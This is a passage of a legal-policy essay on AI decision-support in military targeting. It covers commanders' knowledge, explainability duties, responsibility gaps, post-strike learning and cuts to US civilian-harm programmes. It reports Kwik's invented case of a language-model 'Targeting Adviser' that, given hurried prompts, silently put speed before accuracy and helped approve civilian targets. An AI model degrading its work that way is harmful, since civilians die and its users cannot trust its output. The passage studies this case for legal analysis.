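An explanation of one recommendation reveals little about what a general knew. Evidence about many recommendations, such as a monthly report that analysts spent 20 seconds on each file and rejected none, is more useful. The judges in the Hostage case would not ordinarily let an army commander deny knowledge of reports received at headquarters. It is doubtful whether this rule covers raw logs that nobody has summarised, because the judges reasoned that staff write reports specially for the commander.

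Knowing about a crime does not by itself make someone guilty of it. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *The Hostages Trial*, the judges were sure that Hermann Foertsch, a chief of staff, had known of unlawful acts. They acquitted him because he had no command authority in the field and the prosecution had not proved that he ordered, abetted or took "a consenting part" in any crime. By that reasoning, an engineer would not be a war criminal just for knowing that the estimate program undercounted families, though the army could discipline an engineer who had a duty to report the fault.

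### The program's reasons and the commander's reasons

The "reasons" people attribute to a system are the causes of its output, which an investigator can find inside the program. A commander's reasons are beliefs about the target, the harm and the military advantage. The program can work properly when the commander's reasons are poor, and vice versa.

Suppose the program nominated the warehouse only because it had learned to associate lorries with rockets, and the analyst then photographed launch tubes on the loading dock. The commander attacked a lawful target for a sound reason, although the program's reason for nominating it was poor. Now suppose the program had strong evidence of rockets, but the commander looked only at the green border on the page. An explanation of the program would make the decision look careful, even though the commander had not examined the evidence.

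In a criminal trial, the system's evidence cannot replace the commander's beliefs, because the prosecution has to prove what the accused knew. The proportionality rule is more open to argument, because in *Galić* the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person "could have expected". One could argue from this that good evidence in the system makes an attack lawful whatever the commander was thinking. This is the best argument for letting the system's explanation stand in for the commander's.

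A later explanation helps in judging a commander's decision only if it identifies evidence the commander could reasonably have used. That includes a photograph the commander could have opened with one click, but not a pattern spread over millions of numbers inside a neural network. Some states also say the commander must actually make the judgement. Sullivan's Lieber Institute article cites Canada's position that commanders must have an "honest and reasonable expectation" about what the attack will contribute. A commander who looked only at a green border on a screen had no such expectation.

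In a paper for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, Dorsey warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified" and still break the law. The warehouse strike could be one of them, since it passed the value model's test but may have broken the duty to take precautions.

### Careless reliance on an opaque output

Commanders have long used sources whose workings they could not inspect, such as informants and sniffer dogs, so it would be strange to call a commander unreasonable just because the source is a program. The legal question is whether the commander had good grounds to trust the program for the task it was given.

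Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, gives a useful test from moral philosophy. People who are poorly informed are not to blame for what follows unless, by their own actions, they prevented themselves from being better informed. Applied to targeting, this suggests several signs of unreasonable reliance:

- The system has no test results from comparable conditions, and the commander knows this or could have learned it by asking.
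- The output lacks something that a competent officer would look for, such as the date of a picture.
- Other evidence contradicts the output, and nobody has tried to resolve the conflict.
- An independent check was quick, and the target was not urgent.

Maven's accuracy in desert terrain has reportedly been below 30% at times. An officer who knew this and approved a desert target based only on Maven's output would be hard to defend. The same officer might reasonably trust a well-tested missile alarm with ten seconds left to react, even without knowing how it works.

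Commanders may also rely on a later explanation to make up for a poor review. Suppose an officer approved the warehouse after a glance, and investigators then found, through a faithful explanation, that the program had relied on recent pictures of launch tubes. The explanation would show that the target was lawful, but not that the officer did everything feasible to verify it, because Article 57 requires that effort before the attack. The breach may have harmed nobody, which would matter for compensation and the officer's punishment, but another careless approval could lead to an attack on a civilian warehouse.

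The explanation could support one argument for clearing the officer, but it is a weak one. If the explanation proves that the system already held all the evidence anyone could have obtained, and that the evidence all pointed to the same conclusion, a longer review would have changed nothing, and the officer could argue that no further feasible check existed. However, the officer did not know this on the night, and the Rendulic rule excludes discoveries made later.

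A careful review can also be sound when a later explanation shows that the program nominated the target on poor grounds. If the analyst checked the loading dock and the date of every picture, her review is still sound even if the program turns out to have nominated the building because of a pattern on its roof.

### Whether the law requires explainability

No IHL treaty mentions explainability. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) accept that nothing explicitly bans opaque AI, but argue that using it can still break the law. They find that opacity obstructs duties at three points in a weapon's life.

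Before adopting a weapon, a state has to know that its forces can direct it at military targets. Tests can estimate how reliable a program is, but battlefield data may differ greatly from the training data, and nobody can test every situation. Engineers who cannot interpret the program will also struggle to tell whether it has learned to recognize military targets or got the right answers by accident.

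Before an attack, a commander has to foresee its effects. Kwik and Van Engers want the commander to have a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in that place, including how the enemy might mislead it, but they do not expect commanders to study an algorithm in the field. Engineers must therefore find the system's weaknesses earlier and tell commanders about them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. One of the main causes was that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them.

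After an unlawful attack, the state must find out what went wrong, prevent it from happening again and prosecute the most serious violations. If nobody can establish why the system failed, the state may be unable to do any of this.

Kwik and Van Engers conclude that "an argument could be made" that no state can use a fully opaque system and comply with IHL. This conclusion is narrow, because they wrote mainly about physical robots and set aside purely digital systems that support tactical decisions. They also distinguish full opacity from a milder kind, in which experts can at least rank the inputs roughly by importance. The program that nominated the warehouse has the milder kind, since an investigator could rerun it and learn that it would not have nominated the warehouse without both the lorries and the intercepts.

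The argument against a duty of explainability is that the law requires care but never prescribes the means. A commander has to predict what a system will do, but Wood argues that this does not require an account of its inner workings. If an opaque system made fewer mistakes than an explainable one, a strict duty of explainability could even increase civilian deaths. Recent state practice also offers little support for such a duty. NATO's first AI strategy named "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle, but Sullivan notes that the revised strategy sets no goals for explainability.

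Sullivan thinks this is a mistake because the existing rules presuppose explanations. A US naval handbook, for example, tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts when they decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. He doubts that commanders can do so if they do not know the facts behind the software's answer. He also argues that verification is difficult for a commander who does not know what information led to the nomination or how much weight it received.

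His argument shows that commanders need evidence, but not necessarily an explanation of the software. Pictures of launch tubes allow an analyst to verify the warehouse even if nobody can explain why the program nominated it. When the score is the only evidence, however, the analyst needs an explanation of it to verify the target. If software lists a man as a fighter because of his phone habits and does not specify which habits, the analyst has nothing to check. An army that attacks him anyway has broken the duty to verify, even without a separate duty of explainability.

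Sullivan also points out that a model can be opaque for other reasons, such as deliberate secrecy or the user's lack of technical knowledge. For a court, secrecy may be the worst obstacle. Even if researchers made the estimate program perfectly explainable, a judge would learn nothing if the army classified the result.

### Accuracy against explanation

Kwik and Van Engers later took up the problem that the most accurate programs are often the hardest to explain. According to the Asser Institute's summary (2024), simpler algorithms are easier to understand but predict less well, which leads to more errors, while a less explainable weapon makes it harder to hold its users accountable for its errors. According to the abstract of their paper *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and a state that has met both minimums should put performance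 first.

The chapter offers qualitative guidelines, which a hypothetical example with numbers can illustrate. Suppose the law requires a system to be at least 85% accurate and to identify the main evidence behind each nomination.

| System | Correct nominations | What the staff can learn about each nomination |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Every step |
| B | 88% | The main evidence, with its dates |
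| C | 92% | The main evidence |
| D | 96% | Nothing |

A is too inaccurate and D explains too little. B and C meet the minimums for both accuracy and explanation, so the army should choose C, although B explains more.

That is sensible for a weapon that acts alone. With decision support, a person reviews the recommendation before the attack, so the errors that matter are those the reviewer misses. In 100 nominations, B makes 12 errors and C makes 8. If the dates help reviewers catch 60% of B's errors, and they catch 30% of C's, about five wrong nominations get through with B and nearly six with C. The army should therefore compare the systems with its own analysts using them. It cannot assume that B would do better, because the experiments on whether explanations help reviewers gave mixed results.

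Minimum standards for explainability are also hard to set, because few people would agree on how to measure it and different users need different things from it. Kwik's talk slides, *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026), describe a wider tension between abstract legal norms and technically complicated systems. Developers often lack legal expertise and struggle to turn IHL into specifications, while the people who evaluate and use the systems may overlook important factors. A rule that a system must be "sufficiently explainable" would leave all of them with the same problem of applying an abstract norm to a complicated system.

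### Does responsibility fall into a gap?

Some writers fear that nobody will be responsible when a learning system causes an unlawful death. They argue that courts do not normally punish people for results they could not have foreseen, and that nobody can foresee every mistake of a program whose workings nobody understands.

Kwik and Van Engers use an American case about financial markets to explain why this makes intent difficult to prove. The trader Michael Coscia used an algorithm to place orders that he planned to cancel, which misled other traders. The court convicted him largely because a witness testified that he had asked for this function. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, it might have discovered the trick itself, and there would have been no proof of his intent. Similarly, a ministry could tell a program to maximise the number of confirmed targets, and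 the program could learn to favour family homes because fighters are easy to find there.

An opaque program can also make causation hard to establish. If a gust of wind blows a missile into a block of flats, the person who fired it still caused the deaths, provided a reasonable person could have foreseen the wind. When an opaque program is involved, the court may know only that the wrong building was hit. The cause might have been an enemy decoy, the weather, an operator's setting or all three, and until it is identified, the court cannot say whether a reasonable user would have foreseen it.

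Devitt adds that the wrong person may be blamed. To be blameworthy, people must understand the situation, be able to intervene and be free to decide. An analyst with 20 seconds per file may meet none of these conditions. Devitt expects society to punish such operators anyway, because it wants to hold someone accountable, while those who built and deployed the system face few consequences. The analyst then becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

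The usual reply is that responsibility rests on decisions people made before using the system. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that if operators could study a system's explanations in simulations and then choose which tasks to give it, investigators could trace failures to whoever chose the tasks. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient. West thinks the main task is to define the predictability, training and discipline that commanders need before they can rely on a system for which they are liable.

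The warehouse strike partly supports this reply. People set the score needed for a nomination at 0.7, approved a page that did not show when the pictures were taken, and decided that messages from online sources would not reach the commander. They had months to make these decisions, whereas the commander had four minutes. If their software was too unpredictable to use safely, the fault lay in deploying it.

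The reply is strongest for state responsibility, because the state is responsible for all of these decisions whether or not anyone can name the person who made them. It also supports disciplinary action, but it is much weaker for criminal law. An official who approved the page in 2024 had no particular attack in mind and did not know that clearly excessive harm would follow. Article 28 also does not cover an official who commands no forces. Even a lower standard, which requires only foreseeing a risk and accepting it, would not be met if the official had no idea how the system worked, and ICC judges rejected that standard in the *Bemba* case in 2009.

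A gap in criminal responsibility therefore remains, but most of it predates AI. The law of war crimes has never punished every careless killing, and an officer who misreads a photograph on his own may escape conviction for the same reason as one who trusts a program. Opaque software widens the gap by making it easier for people to remain ignorant and harder to prove that they knew. Kwik and Van Engers call this an undesirable way to shield users and designers.

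An explanation may also change how armies describe civilian deaths. Devitt draws on the American political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from deaths that result from an organisation's own rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that people often mistake the second kind for accidents. "The algorithm made an error" sounds like an accident, and without an explanation people may accept that description. An explanation that traces the eleven deaths to a page without dates shows that they resulted from a design that people chose and could have changed.

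Explanations can create a perverse incentive. A user who knew about a weakness is easier to blame than one who did not, so an army worried about liability might prefer software that nobody can examine. The judges in the Hostage case refused to let a general benefit from his own failure to obtain information. The same reasoning could apply to a ministry that buys software without access to its logs and then pleads that it cannot find out what went wrong. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

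## Using post-strike findings to correct later attacks

The investigator in the warehouse case traced the eleven deaths to a page that did not show the date of its pictures. If that finding stays in the investigator's file, the software will show other commanders undated pictures too. Staff are supposed to prevent this in the last step of the targeting cycle, when they assess one attack and use the results to plan the next.

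### When a failure becomes foreseeable

The Rendulic rule protects commanders who could not have known of a danger. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) asks how long that protection should last once signs of the danger appear.

One of his invented cases is the Targeting Adviser, a language model that helps officers analyse targets through a chat window. It passed its tests and worked well in earlier deployments. After a month of use, a non-governmental organisation reported that many of the approved targets were civilians. The officers were under pressure and wrote hurried prompts, and the model responded by putting speed before accuracy. Even its engineers did not know it could do this.

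Kwik accepts the first wrong strikes as accidents because neither the testers nor the officers were careless. He objects to those later in the month, when the software had not changed but people could have known more about it. If reports of the mistakes reach the officers on the tenth day, they become part of the information available to a reasonable commander. Kwik considers it unreasonable to keep using the system despite such warnings, so a mistaken strike that would have been an accident on day three may be a failure of precautions on day 25.

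Most existing review rules would not require anyone to review the system again. Australia and the United Kingdom, for example, review a weapon again when someone modifies it or changes its use, and nobody had modified the Targeting Adviser. Kwik therefore wants legal approval to stay provisional. Reviewers would collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints, and could quickly restrict or withdraw approval. Drug regulators and commercial software companies already work in a similar way.

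A new review could easily take more than a month, so commanders in the field also have to react. In Kwik's other case, autonomous drones kill civilians because a pattern in the local traditional dress, seen from one angle, confuses the software. The platoon commanders know only that the victims were local people. One stops using the drones, another flies them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, and a third uses them only to stop counter-attacks in places without civilians. Kwik accepts all three responses. He rejects the response of a fourth commander, who keeps flying the drones as long as nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothes, because that commander is guessing at the cause.

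Until the cause is known, Kwik wants commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation. That means suspending the Targeting Adviser. If engineers then discovered that hurried prompts affect the system, the army could resume using it and tell officers to avoid words such as "faster". But a model that reacts to hurry may also react to anger or enthusiasm, so Kwik thinks it prudent to retire the system and test it extensively.

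He offers all this as best practice, not binding law. Article 36 refers to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, which gives little support to a duty to review it afterwards. The duty of constant care supports such a duty better. The US Law of War Manual also lists assessments after attacks under feasible precautions.

The weakness of the argument is that a risk becomes foreseeable only if someone records the failures. Kwik acknowledges that without monitoring, a court could not call inaction unreasonable, and that a commander who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind required for a crime. An army could therefore protect its officers by not monitoring for failures. The Hostage tribunal offers a partial answer, since it refused to excuse ignorance that a general had brought on himself.

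Human Rights Watch welcomes responsible iteration, but objects to iterating on the battlefield as a substitute for finding out how a system behaves before an army fields it. Kwik assumes that the army has already tested and reviewed the system, so the two positions are compatible in principle, though in practice a promise to learn from mistakes could make it easier to field a system too early.

### Measuring the same harm before and after

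Staff can learn from an estimate only if they compare it with a result that covers the same things. According to research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan that Kwik cites, American assessments after attacks often rest on incomplete data. They mostly address whether the attack achieved its military aim or needs repeating, and seldom cover its effect on civilians.

Jessica Dorsey proposes that armies measure the same elements of civilian harm before and after each strike, and thinks the duty to take precautions arguably requires this. Her broad definition of harm includes damage to infrastructure as well as deaths. Suppose the warehouse blast also cut off the water to 300 homes. If the estimate covered only deaths, there would be no prediction to compare with the loss of water, so it would not count as an error. If the forms completed before and after the strike both had a line for water, an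 expected zero beside an observed 300 would show that the estimate had missed it. Dorsey wants armies to use the comparison in training, include accounts from the communities they hit, and change their methods where estimates are consistently too high or too low.

Suppose the army in the warehouse case uses the same estimate program for five more strikes. The first three rows below are in date order.

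| Target | Displaced families sheltering nearby | Expected deaths | Deaths found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Yes | 2 | 11 |
| Garage | Yes | 4 | 13 |
| Office | Yes | 1 | 8 |
| Fuel store | No | 3 | 2 |
| Bridge | No | 2 | 3 |
| Radio mast | No | 1 | 1 |

The program predicted 13 deaths in total, and the strikes caused 38, almost three times as many. Where no families were sheltering, it predicted six deaths and there were six, but where families were sheltering, it predicted seven and there were 32. The extra 25 deaths come to about eight per strike, whatever the estimate was, because the program counts a building's usual occupants and misses the people who have moved in. Multiplying every future estimate by three would therefore overestimate deaths where no families are sheltering and underestimate them where families are.

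Suppose the next target is a shop in the same town that the program treats as empty. Multiplying the program's estimate by three still gives zero expected deaths, while adding eight gives eight. The commander should first have someone check the shop, by drone or otherwise, since precautions come before proportionality. If the shop and its neighbours are empty, the estimate of zero can stand. If nobody can check, the commander has to weigh about eight civilian deaths against the military advantage, and the attack may be excessive even if it would have been lawful with none expected. Three strikes are limited evidence for the figure of eight, but they are a better basis than the estimates of a program that has missed the families every time.

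The army could have avoided the deaths at the warehouse by flying one more drone, so those deaths were not a genuine accident in Kwik's sense. Even if they had been, a second shortfall of nine at the garage should have made a careful officer suspicious. Anyone who had seen both results could have foreseen the error in the office strike, but the officer who approved that strike may have belonged to another brigade and seen neither.

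### Where findings get lost

Aerial pictures can show a collapsed roof but not the people under it. If the army had relied on such pictures and counted only eight of the 32 deaths in the town, the program's prediction of seven would have looked almost perfect. Retraining the program on those counts would then reinforce its tendency to underestimate deaths.

CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon attributed 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen. Pentagon staff used intelligence, imagery and public reporting, but visited no sites and interviewed nobody. Airwars estimated that at least 258 civilians may have died in the same campaign. The Pentagon's figures for the three strikes could be right despite the gap, because the military was still assessing 15 other incidents. After the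 Kabul drone strike of 2021, Central Command reported "significant secondary explosions" from the car. Just Security describes how journalists tested that claim with security-camera footage, witnesses, explosives experts and evidence from the site, and found nothing to support it.

Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, which runs the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, the command replied that it did not have the infrastructure to handle such reports. The Intercept (2026) reported that in May 2026 the American commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. If a headquarters cannot receive or check such reports, its records may look the same as if nobody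 had died.

In Kwik's drone case, each platoon sees one or two odd deaths and attributes them to bad luck. The pattern appears only when the platoons tell one another or a superior compares their reports. The software supplier has even less access to this evidence. Its engineers will probably hear about a crash, but a wrong estimate of two deaths causes no error message, and they cannot correct it if the army classifies the result. Kwik suggests that systems log every input and output, like a flight recorder. The logs would help to reconstruct a failure once someone has noticed it.

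Allied forces may not learn from each other either. In November 2023, two years after the US strike in Kabul on a man who had loaded water into his car, an Israeli missile killed a woman and three granddaughters near the border with Lebanon. Just Security notes that they too had been handling jugs of water. The similarity does not prove that the jugs led to the Israeli strike, but it suggests that analysts in both forces should ask whether the containers they see someone loading hold water.

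A finding can go out of date when the software changes. If the supplier updates the estimate program in June so that it counts displaced families, a commander who still adds eight deaths will count those families twice and may call off a lawful attack. Worse, staff may trust the update and stop adding eight, although nobody has tested the new version in this town. The army can avoid both mistakes by recording the software version with every finding and, after an update, running the old strikes through the new program with the stored inputs. If the new version predicts about 32 deaths for the three strikes near the families, the commander can drop the correction.

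Some writers think that a program that keeps learning in the field invalidates its legal review as soon as an army uses it. Kwik considers this fear often overstated, because changing individual numbers inside a network does not fundamentally change how it behaves. A finding can also expire while the software stays the same, for instance if the families it concerned go home in July.

### The American programme

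The Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022 to make learning from past strikes routine. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) describes its aim as better tracking, investigation and reduction of civilian harm. The plan also called for specialists in preventing harm to join targeting teams before attacks, according to Salon's *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). It called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Federal law requires the Pentagon to maintain the plan's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

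Not everyone thought the plan suited a major war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with a power such as China, where the pace and scale would be different. According to its text, the plan can be scaled to such a conflict.

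The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (13 May 2026) assessed how well the department had carried out the plan. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the inspector general found progress until early 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision on their proposals, but funding ended, meetings stopped, and staff left or moved to other jobs. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, an Arabic account of the findings, reports that by the end of 2025 the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives and had left 133 actions unfinished.

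The cut that most hinders the correction of later attacks may be the military's decision to stop funding its database for tracking civilian harm. The table of six strikes is a small version of such a database, and without one it is hard to compare the warehouse strike with the garage strike. Few people remain to make such comparisons. Truthout reports that the Center of Excellence has nine staff, down from 40, and that Central Command's civilian-harm team has one person, down from ten. Airwars counted 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel struck in Iran in 40 days. If US forces struck half of them, one person spending an hour on each would need more than four years of full-time work.

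The inspector general wrote that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. Just Security went further, saying the report shows violations of both the policy and the law. Wes Bryant, who used to run harm assessments at the center, called the report a "whitewash" that played down a deliberate dismantling. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from restructuring and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm.

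*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 advised him to keep the programme, so military commanders do not seem to have asked for the cuts. By August 2026 the department was considering whether to restore part of the programme.

Meanwhile, software has taken over some of the work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. According to Truthout, service members also use Maven and another tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment around targets. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The official may be right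 about searching images, since nine people cannot look at everything. But if one system both helps to find a target and describes who lives around it, a single outdated file can make both the target and the description wrong. A description written before a strike also cannot replace a count of the dead afterwards.

### Audits and Congress

Investigations usually begin with a report of civilian deaths, so they miss careless strikes that happened to kill nobody and strikes whose victims had no way to complain. In a routine audit, reviewers would instead select strikes in advance or at random, regardless of the outcome.

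Such audits would also discourage shortcuts. Lawfare argued that one of the most disturbing revelations in The New York Times's investigation of Pentagon casualty files was that forces had routinely circumvented the careful targeting process, and it called for a practical step to deter this. If a unit failed to check the age of its pictures in 20 of its 200 strikes, auditors who pulled 20 files at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of those failures. The auditors would need to work outside the unit's chain of command and have access to the decision record, including the software's logs. The DoD Inspector General (2026) already does something similar on a larger scale, and on 11 May announced an evaluation of Southern Command's targeting cycle.

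Post-strike auditing also came up at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. According to Oliverio, critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The warning also applies to post-strike assessment, because an army that strikes its next thousand targets before anyone examines the first thousand can repeat an error many times without learning of it.

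Congress could turn some of these ideas into law through the annual defence bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compared the House and Senate drafts in July. The Senate version would create a repository of failures by autonomous weapons and military AI, and the House version would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. The House version would also extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, and require that people can audit and trace those systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* links that proposal to the use of decision support for planning strikes on Iran. The directive does not currently cover a separate program that nominates targets, and the proposal would change that. The two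 chambers still had to negotiate a common text.

The drafts contain much less about civilians. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically required AI-specific assessments of civilian harm, or dealt with investigations after strikes in which AI had contributed to harm. Most of the monitoring in the drafts concerns technical failures, so a repository might record that a program had crashed but omit the warehouse case, where the program worked as its designers intended.

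### International proposals

Human Rights Watch, together with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted rules and safeguards. It wants states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. In a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva in June 2026, it also called for common good practices on auditing, reporting and post-action review, and for accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

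The moratorium is the hardest of these measures to obtain because the armies that use such systems regard them as an advantage. It is also unclear whether a moratorium would cover a program that only warns of a school near a target. Disclosure and common review practices would require less of governments because the software would stay in use, but they could still give outsiders the evidence to decide whether a moratorium is necessary.

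The Geneva discussions followed from General Assembly resolution 80/58, which the UN adopted in December 2025, a few months after the Secretary-General published a report on military AI. Such resolutions are non-binding recommendations, as are the declarations that groups of states have adopted outside the UN. These include the 2023 Call to Action and 2024 Blueprint for Action from the summits on responsible military AI (REAIM), and the 2025 Paris Declaration on human control of weapons. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 comes closest to addressing records, since it calls for auditable methods and documentation. Human Rights Watch criticises these texts for their abstract language about "responsibility", which it says can obscure states' existing obligations.

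Those obligations are binding but general. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires its parties to review new weapons and their commanders to report breaches. It does not mention software logs or a comparison of expected with actual deaths. For American forces, the more specific duties come from Congress, which has required yearly reports on civilian casualties since its 2018 defence bill. The Pentagon reported nearly 500 deaths for 2017, one for 2023, two for 2024 and 153 for 2025. These totals show Congress that deaths rose in 2025, but they do not show an officer planning the next strike which estimates were wrong or why.
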